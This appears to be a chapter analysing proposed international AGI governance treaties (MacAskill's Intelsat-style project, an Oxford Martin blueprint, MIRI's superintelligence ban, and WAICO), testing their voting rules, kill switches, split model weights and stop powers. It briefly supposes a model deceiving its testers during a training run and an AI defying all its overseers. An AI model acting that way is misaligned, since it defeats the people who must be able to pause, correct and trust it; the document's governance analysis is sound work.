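MacAskill sets out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong and gives them so that others can criticize the plan. Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to take part.

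The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations elsewhere without its permission. It would divide its equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
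| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members, which buy their shares in stages | 23% | Governments only |

A country is in good standing, whether or not it joins the project, if it neither trains frontier models without permission nor attacks members, for example by hacking them. The draft reserves 10 percent of the project for these countries, with half split equally and half by population. If some 190 countries qualified, India would receive about 0.9 percent of the project and Estonia about 0.03 percent. Neither share would be enough for a seat on the board of governors, because a seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

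### Who could decide what

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, so the four chip-industry states could do it without the Five Eyes.

If governments bought all the equity for sale and the reserved 10 percent also carried votes, the United States would have 52 percent of the vote and need another 14.67 points to reach two-thirds. The draft does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 percent. If they had equal shares, five of them would add about 9.4 points. That would be enough founders, but the vote would fall 5.3 points short. All eight would bring the total to 67 percent, just above the threshold. The others could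 never pass a major decision against the United States, because they would hold at most 48 percent.

This calculation changes if some of the equity carries no votes. Companies may buy shares but not vote, and the project would start work before it had sold all its shares. The draft does not specify whether two-thirds would then mean two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity.

| Equity that votes | How the project counts two-thirds | US position on a major decision |
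|---|---|---|
| All 100% | Of all equity | Has 52%, needs 14.67 points more |
| All except the 23% for sale | Of voting equity | Has 52 of 77, or 67.5%, enough alone |
| Only the founders' 67% | Of voting equity | Has 52 of 67, or 77.6%, enough alone |
| Only the founders' 67% | Of all equity | Needs 14.67 of the other founders' 15 points |

In the last case, any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. The same division of equity can therefore either let the United States decide alone or give almost every founder a veto.

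The founders' test would prevent the first of these outcomes, but the appended treaty text, which governments would sign, leaves it out. Under that text, a major decision needs only two-thirds of the vote share. If the project recalculated vote shares as fractions of the voting equity alone, the United States could release model weights, choose the AI's values and amend the treaty without any ally's support. MacAskill probably didn't intend this, since his summary describes the founders' test as a real limit on American power.

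The United States could soon lose its two-thirds of the vote. It falls below that threshold once governments have bought more than one point of the equity for sale if the reserved 10 percent carries votes, or more than 11 points if it doesn't. But excluding a would-be member is a major decision under the treaty text, so while the United States had two-thirds, it could turn away governments whose purchases would end its control and sell to companies instead.

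The treaty text's list of major decisions also has important gaps. It includes choosing the AI company, deploying a model, releasing weights and enforcing the rules, but not starting a training run, setting the budget or appointing the head. It also omits permission for members to train large models outside the project, so the United States could approve a run by an American company and refuse one in Japan. It is unclear whether "deployment" covers using a new model inside the project to speed up AI research. If it doesn't, the United States could start an intelligence explosion by a routine vote.

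### Kill switches and split weights

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches, which MacAskill includes in case the United States tries to take the data centres for itself after creating AGI.

He leaves open how many leaders would have to agree to use them. If one were enough, New Zealand could stop a dangerous project even if the United States wanted it to continue, but so could anyone who bribed or hacked the right office in New Zealand. Suppose each of the nine governments independently had a 2 percent chance per year of trying to stop the project without good reason. The chance of a mistaken stop in any year would be about 17 percent if one government could act alone, but about 0.06 percent if any three had to agree. A threshold of three would therefore prevent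 most mistakes and still let members act without the host's consent.

The switches also have to work against the host's wishes, but American engineers with access to the building might disconnect them before a seizure. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches anyway. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips, it would keep half of the project's computing power whatever the others did.

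The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and distribute them in parts, so that six founders have to agree before anyone can read them. One suitable technique, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the encryption key in a curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder holds one point. Six founders can combine their points to recover the curve and the key, but five points fit every possible key equally well and so reveal nothing about it.

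This protects a stored model better than a running one. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a host that controls the machines might copy the weights while the model is running. Special hardware could make this harder, but the founders would have to trust it to withstand a government with physical access and plenty of time. They would also need to unlock the weights separately for each approved task, because otherwise a single permission to run the model might last indefinitely.

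The treaty text omits both the switches and the split weights. A drafter would have to add them and require any change to them to pass the founders' test.

### How the draft performs on the five tests

The draft does badly on the payment test because it depends heavily on American money. The 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing brings in no money, so if the founders paid for a $100 billion training run before selling any shares, the United States would pay about $78 billion and the other eight founders about $22 billion. If the United States stopped paying, the other eight would have to pay four and a half times as much to finance the run. Existing data centres could keep operating for a while, but half of them would be in the United States.

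The draft has no procedure for dismissing the head. If the ordinary voting rule applied, the United States could dismiss the head over everyone else's objections, or block a dismissal that everyone else wanted. Intelsat's permanent agreement handled this better. Its board appointed the director-general, an assembly with one vote per state had to confirm the choice, and the board could remove the director-general only for cause.

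In the seizure test, the kill switches and split weights give this project more protection than an ordinary international body has. How much more depends on whether the technology would work against the project's most powerful member. If the project hired an American company, Washington could also give that company orders under export control law, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. After a seizure, Washington could add the captured computers to the much larger number that American companies own outside the project.

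The draft partly passes the stop-order test. If the hired company or the AI itself defied all nine founders, the founders could use the switches, and each host could cut the electricity. This would be strong protection against runaway autonomy. But if the United States wanted the programme to continue, the other members could not pass an order to stop it, because they have no majority without the United States. They would have to use the switches outside the voting rules, which the United States would probably call a breach of the treaty.

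In the deadlock test, the default is safe on paper because a run above the threshold needs permission. But the United States can grant that permission alone, so a deadlock could hardly occur unless Washington was undecided. The default works better in disputes over releasing or deploying a model, which stays unreleased until the proposal has the required votes and, if the founders' test applies, the support of six founders.

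### What a time limit can do

The treaty text describes its rules as interim. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. AI might transform research and warfare years before it met this definition. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee, so the United States might choose the people who decide when the five years begin.

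The draft also doesn't say what happens if negotiations fail. If the interim rules continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every alternative. If they expired, the ban on outside training might expire with them, and members would have to fight over who owned the models. Expiry would also put unequal pressure on members to reach a deal, because the state with most of the computers would have less to fear from the project's collapse than its partners would.

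A safer treaty would set the later rules at the start and have them take effect automatically. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by three percentage points a year from the project's third year, whether or not anyone had declared AGI. The first cut would bring it to 49 percent, ending American control of routine decisions, and the fourth would bring it to 40 percent. The United States could keep 52 percent of the profits.

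Copying Intelsat's 40 percent cap would not remove the American veto over major decisions, because the other members would hold only 60 percent of the vote. The drafter could also copy the rule that all governors but three can pass a measure. With only the nine founders on the board, any six of the other eight could then overrule the United States. The United States would find this much harder to accept than a promise to negotiate, which is all it gave in 1964.

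### Why MacAskill accepts American dominance

MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. He proposes it because he thinks the United States would reject anything less favourable, and because the likely alternatives, a national project or private American companies, would also leave the United States dominant. Giving one state a majority would also speed up decisions. The plan would at least give other governments a say over the AI's values, deployment and weights.

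He expects the United States to benefit from shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead or start their own AGI programme. Such threats sound far-fetched today, but he argues that governments would act very differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. He has since grown more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks a mild intelligence explosion is more likely.

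One reader of the published draft objected that it would create a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, claiming that those countries would hold 67 percent of the votes. That share belongs to all nine founders, and the founders' test would stop five of them from acting alone. But the broader complaint holds up, because China and much of the Middle East and South America would have little reason to trust a project that the United States runs from day to day. Europe has also become warier of Washington. Even if China bought the full 23 percent of equity for sale, it would still need more than ten percentage points from others to block a major decision, and it would also give up its own frontier training.

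Another reader asked what MacAskill had learned from the Baruch Plan, which failed when a race was already under way. Part of his answer is to offer benefits to countries outside the project. Those that stop frontier training get equity, cheap access to models and promises that members will not use AI against their sovereignty, while those that refuse lose all AI-related trade. This could work on countries with no serious AI programme. But a rival close to building AGI would have to value those promises more than its own weapons, even though it could not enforce them against a superintelligence.

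A third reply, in defense of shared control, was that private development could concentrate power just as badly. One company might pull ahead, and the heads of the leading companies may have more in common with one another than the leaders of nine countries do. This is a good argument for involving several governments, but a weaker one for giving one of them 52 percent.

Other readers of the earlier Intelsat paper worried that a project with many members would leak. Splitting the weights and limiting membership would help, but secrecy can also keep members from checking what the project does. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. A founder that holds one unreadable part of a model cannot tell from it whether the model is safe, so the treaty should also give every founder access to test results and computer usage records.

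### A partnership without the superpowers

Other governments could instead build frontier AI without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing power but too little to keep up with the frontier alone. These countries now have to choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind by avoiding them. The June order to Anthropic is a good example of the danger of dependence.

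The partnership would pool computers, researchers and data, with a few main sites and other computing spread among the members. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They note that five planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, would together have more than six times the capacity they count for the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who already have well-paid jobs at American companies, so it probably overstates how many would move.

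Cost is the main reason to doubt the plan. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. At the same growth rate, the cost would reach about $38 billion in 2030, which a group of rich countries could afford. MacAskill expects a run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, 26 times as much. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their estimates are uncertain. Their method gives $1.15 billion for 2026, but they note that the head of Anthropic expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as that year. They argue that the partnership need not match American spending if it finds better methods and concentrates on reliable AI for governments and important industries. It might then succeed without reaching the frontier, but its members would still depend on others for the most capable systems.

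The United States would have no votes, money or appointments in this partnership, so it could not use them to capture it. But the partnership would run on American-designed processors, at least at first, and Washington could block further sales. A large member that hosted the main site could also gain too much influence. The blueprint calls for fast decisions, state oversight and operational freedom for the leadership, but leaves the voting rules, payments and appointments to the founding members, so it has no rules yet to judge against the payment, dismissal and deadlock tests.

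The partnership would not restrain American or Chinese developers, and it would add another competitor to the race. But its members would keep capable AI of their own, which would give them leverage they would lose under a sole developer. It could also improve the terms of a later deal with the United States. MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, and four of his founders already control parts of the chip supply. A working partnership would give them the credible alternative that Europe lacked in 1964, and they could use it to insist that the treaty itself include the founders' test.

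## Testing two inspection and cooperation treaties: the MIRI draft and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Intelsat for AGI would give the United States a majority and leave China out. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put both countries jointly in charge and forbid everyone, including them, from building superintelligence. By contrast, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, gives each of its many members a vote but has no power over what anyone builds.

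### The ban and the council that would run it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades, according to the paper. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

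Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at half speed, would need less than six hours, so inspectors would mainly need to find the large clusters.

A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips, monitor training and keep a list of permitted training methods. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the same arrangement and adds that the two may remain the only members. Article III of the draft sets out their powers:

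| Matter | Rule | What one power can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| New policies | Both powers must agree | Block them |
| Decisions of the technical body | They stand unless a Council member vetoes them | Cancel them |
| Director-General | The Council appoints the head for four years, renewable once, and can recall the head | Block an appointment, a second term or a recall |
| Emergency changes | The Director-General makes them, and they lapse after 30 days without Council approval | Let them lapse |
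| Budget | Council members adopt it, pay it and decide how to divide it | Block it |

Neither power alone could capture this body and make it act, because it would need its rival's consent to install a friendly head or pass a rule. But each could stop the body from acting, which is sometimes all a state wants.

The budget is the simplest example. Suppose A and B are the model body's only two Council members and each pays half of its $2 billion budget, while the other eighteen members pay nothing. If A stopped paying, a $1 billion reserve would cover its share for a year. But A could do more damage by refusing to approve the budget, because a proposal without consensus fails under Article III. B could not then lawfully replace the money, and neither could the other eighteen, since only Council members fund the regular budget. Article III leaves open whether last year's spending would continue.

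The Director-General would be harder to remove than José Bustani was at the chemical weapons organization, since no single power could force a recall. But a Director-General who wanted a second term would have to please both governments, and either could leave the post empty because Article III provides no deputy and no other way to fill it.

### Starting a training run and stopping one

A run that needs permission can begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre have approved it in writing. They check that its code uses only permitted methods, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The rule covers every member's runs, so a Japanese company would need the consent of both powers, but no Japanese inspector would have a say over an American run. The default is safe because a run does not start if the inspectors disagree.

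Once a run is under way, the state that wants it to continue has the advantage. The technical body monitors the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. But on the plain wording, each power can veto the body's decisions, including a pause. Article IV requires the inspectors' approval only at the start and has no procedure for withdrawing it.

Suppose China approves an American run, and in its second week the model starts deceiving its testers. The technical body orders a pause. The United States vetoes the order, using the same power China could have used to block the run beforehand, and the run continues lawfully over China's objection. China could open a dispute, but the Council would arbitrate it, and the United States could block any finding against itself.

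A drafter could keep the veto over new rules but remove it for pauses, so that a paused run resumes only when both inspectors approve it again. Either power could then obstruct its rival on a pretext, but it can already do that by refusing approval at the start, so the change would add little to its power.

The power to pause a run also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. On 1,000 H100s at half speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 23 days. On 100,000, it would finish the same day, before inspectors had examined much. Article IV doesn't limit the number of chips in each run, though such a limit might help as much as the power to pause it.

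### Emergency powers that lapse

A better training method can make a computation limit unsafe within days, and governments can take months to agree on a new one. The MIRI draft therefore lets the Director-General immediately change the computation thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

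This guards well against runaway autonomy, because a head who abused the power would have it for a month, and the members would not need to win a vote to end the abuse. It protects less well against the danger that prompted the change, because the rules return to the looser version when the month ends.

Suppose researchers find a way to train models with a hundredth of the computation. A run just below 10²² operations, which needs nobody's permission, could then produce a model that used to take almost 10²⁴. The Director-General could lower every threshold a hundredfold, but if either power withheld its consent, the reduction would lapse after 30 days. From day 31, anyone in a member state could lawfully train such a model without telling the technical body. The same problem could arise gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability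 falls to a third of its previous level each year, which would amount to a hundredfold reduction in a little over four years. They would restrict research partly to prevent this, but if some research continued despite the restrictions, the thresholds would have to keep falling, and either power could block every permanent reduction.

The wording also leaves three gaps. Each power has a general veto over the technical body, so one power might be able to cancel an emergency change on the first day. The Director-General might reissue the same change on day 31. The clause also doesn't limit emergency changes to tighter rules, so the Director-General could argue that security required a higher threshold.

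A better clause would allow only changes that tighten the limits, protect those changes from a veto for the 30 days, and forbid repeating a change without new evidence. It could also let either power extend a change once, for perhaps 90 days. A power that extended a change to hurt its rival would also restrict its own developers, but that would deter it less if only the rival was ready to train.

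### Why each power would keep its own verification

Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips. They would therefore have both powers keep verifying the treaty with their own satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. The technical body would give both powers its information about declared training runs.

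The Council's rules are another reason to keep separate verification. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The Council has to approve it by consensus, so the United States could apparently block an inspection on American soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it. If the two-member Council adopted that rule, the United States would need China's vote to stop a visit, because three-quarters of two members means both.

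National verification protects the United States and China in a way that voting rules cannot. If the United States got the technical body to clear a suspicious site, China would still have its own evidence. Both would also keep monitoring if a budget dispute shut the technical body down. Most other members have no comparable intelligence services, so they would depend on what the two powers or the technical body chose to tell them. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test new models, but the details would stay secret unless the Director-General thought that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction.

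That leaves the other members with little protection if the two powers agree to cheat. The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, even above 10²⁴ operations, and only a Council member can object. If both governments wanted stronger military AI, they could appoint a compliant head, exempt their own projects, and have their inspectors refuse everyone else's. Washington and Beijing would then have captured the body together, through the kind of private bargain that Stone's work on informal control would lead one to expect. They might not have to break the treaty, since MIRI's summary says amendments need only the Council's consensus.

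### The case for a small council and the case against it

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council mainly by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI states, and that rules can adapt faster when fewer governments must consent to a change. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every state in the treaty, but not on the Council. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all the others by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

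The MIRI draft leaves room for more Council members, such as states with special leverage over AI development. Taiwan, with its chip factories, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear sites. The Council can also invite other members to join debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. MIRI answers the charge that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence first and leave control of it to between one and ten people.

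A state outside the Council would have several reasons to object to the draft. If it joined the treaty, it would have to gather its chips into monitored sites, restrict its researchers and show its training code to the technical body, all under rules that two other governments could change. Members would deny advanced AI chips to any state that stayed out. The draft also permits targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence when other methods have failed. The Council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, so if one of the two powers had carried it out, that power would be judging its own action.

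UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was not discussing the MIRI draft, but his objection would also apply to its two-member Council.

Adding members under the same rules would give each newcomer a veto over the technical body. If each Council member independently had a 10 percent chance of vetoing a justified pause, the chance of at least one veto would be 19 percent with two members and 52 percent with seven. New members would presumably also need the consent of both powers, so each power could keep out the other's allies.

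The argument from speed is good for tightening limits, which may be urgent, but much weaker for exemptions, since little would be lost if a dangerous training run waited another month. In the model body, an exemption from the ban could require the consent of A, B and ten of the other eighteen members. A and B would keep their vetoes and could still lower a threshold in an afternoon, but they could no longer exempt themselves from the ban in private. They might refuse to give up that freedom, but the other members would then learn of the refusal before they signed.

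### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Twenty-nine states signed the treaty on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more signed on July 30 and 31, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 states had signed.

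The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved ratification on November 6. Three days later, the foreign ministry described China as the first state to do so.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the WAICO agreement in August 2026. The agreement confines the organization to civilian AI and gives it the tasks of matching AI suppliers with users, training people, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. None of these functions involves inspecting data centres, licensing developers or building frontier AI.

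A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can meet when two-thirds of the members are present. It decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach one has failed, two-thirds of those present and voting are enough. No state has a veto once the Council votes. Assuming that nobody abstains, the rule works out like this:

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed at the smallest possible meeting | Votes needed if everyone attends |
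|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras warns that with only three members, a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if two states met, one abstained, and abstentions did not count. He also says 13 votes would be needed with 29 members, which is one fewer than two-thirds of 20, rounded up.

But he is right to worry about the early period. With 38 members, China would need 25 others to pass a decision at a full meeting and 12 others to block one. With three members, it would need only one other to pass a decision. The other two could outvote it, but states that ratify early are likely to be close to China. The first members may settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues, and they decide which new states to admit. Members could reduce the risk by making these early decisions provisional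 until, say, fifteen states have ratified.

The largest unknown is how the Secretariat's head is appointed. Magliveras reports that the Council elects its own chair with regard to fair geographical distribution, but he doesn't describe how the head is chosen or dismissed. If the Council used its ordinary voting rule, 13 of the 38 states could block any appointment and leave an acting head in place. If the acting head came from China, the host state, China would have a reason to prolong the vacancy.

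A member of the World AI Cooperation Organization can leave after at least a year's notice but still owes its unpaid dues. The MIRI draft also requires a year's notice, but a departing state must cooperate while the others make sure it cannot build superintelligence. A small state could hardly refuse, but if the United States or China did, the others would again have to rely on sanctions and threats.

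### Who could pay for WAICO

WAICO's members will pay annual assessed contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay.

The agreement also permits gifts from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, as well as income from joint projects. The Council must approve each gift, which may not distort the organization's purposes. Magliveras assumes that "governments" means those of non-members, since members already pay dues, but Chinese companies could give money whether or not he is right.

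Magliveras mentions no cap on a donor's share. If dues brought in $20 million and Chinese companies gave $60 million, the companies would supply three-quarters of the income, and a Council that rejected the next gift would have to cut most of its programmes. The gifts would leave the organization dependent on one country, even though each might pass the test against distortion. A cap on each country's total, like the regional cap that Bollinger and colleagues propose, would prevent this.

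Project income could eventually make the Secretariat somewhat less dependent on its members, as fees did at the World Intellectual Property Organization. But a small training and standards office could do little harm with that independence, so the donors are the more pressing concern.

### What the text permits and what observers fear

Magliveras's account mentions no extra votes, veto or reserved post for China. But China hosts the headquarters, was the first to ratify and has taken most of the initiative so far. According to Xinhua, China describes WAICO's priorities as practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

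Observers worry more about how China might use the organization. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has, so far, carried out. He cites Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. Magliveras also asks whether WAICO might adopt binding principles on AI, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. The functions he lists include aligning governance rules, but not clearly the power to bind a member that voted no. The voting rule would matter far more if the Council claimed that power, because 26 of 38 states could then impose rules on the other 12.

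Influence of this kind is not capture if the members want it. A developing country may reasonably prefer cheap Chinese systems and a common position at the UN to having little say elsewhere. It would be capture if the Secretariat presented a Chinese position as the members' own, or if the scheme for matching suppliers with users favoured Chinese companies in breach of its rules.

Members could check the matching scheme with ordinary records. Suppose Chinese companies made half of the qualified bids for 20 similar contracts and won 15. If each contract were equally likely to go to a Chinese or a non-Chinese company, Chinese companies would win 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. Better prices might explain the result, but members would then be entitled to see them.

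A captured WAICO could still do some harm, such as tying a health ministry to one supplier for a decade or writing standards that shut out competitors. But its members can buy elsewhere and ignore its advice, and it has no inspectors to misdirect or model weights to steal. WAICO therefore doesn't currently need many of the safeguards that an AI developer would. Those safeguards would be justified if it began to certify AI systems or run its own large computing centres.

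### Both treaties under the five tests

| Test | MIRI draft | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fails, because either power can block the whole budget | Passes if dues cover the core work, but not if it comes to rely on Chinese gifts |
| Dismissal | Partly passes: one power cannot force a recall, but it can prevent one | Unclear without a known procedure |
| Seizure | Partly passes: both powers would soon know, but might not be able to respond | Passes, since the host would gain little |
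| Stop order | Passes if both powers want the body to stop | Passes with a two-thirds vote, at low stakes |
| Deadlock | Passes before a declared run starts, but not afterwards or at a hidden site | Fails, because it has no power over the run |

Article III of the MIRI draft does not name a headquarters. Whichever state hosted the technical body could seize its record of where the world's AI chips are, along with any models that members had handed over, though these would mostly be well below the frontier. A greater danger is that the United States or China expels the inspectors from its data centres, where the treaty has gathered its chips. The rival would notice, but the first forbidden training run could finish within hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place shortens the warning time. They rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the ban, but a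 threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would be hard to believe.

WAICO's headquarters would give China an office, some correspondence and perhaps details of what members wanted to buy. The other members could meet elsewhere, though they would have to replace any Chinese money at the same time.

Neither organization is likely to get out of control. The MIRI technical body builds no AI, depends on states to let it into their facilities, and can have its decisions cancelled by a single veto. But members outside the Council could not stop it by themselves. If the two powers supported an exemption that all of these members opposed, the members would be facing capture, and the treaty would give them no vote that could block it.

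In the deadlock test, A's inspectors could refuse permission for B's dangerous run under the MIRI draft if B had declared it. If the computers were at a hidden site, B could block the challenge inspection, and A would have to act on its own intelligence. WAICO would have no inspectors to report the run. Another member could raise the matter in the Council, but B would be free to go ahead even after a unanimous vote.
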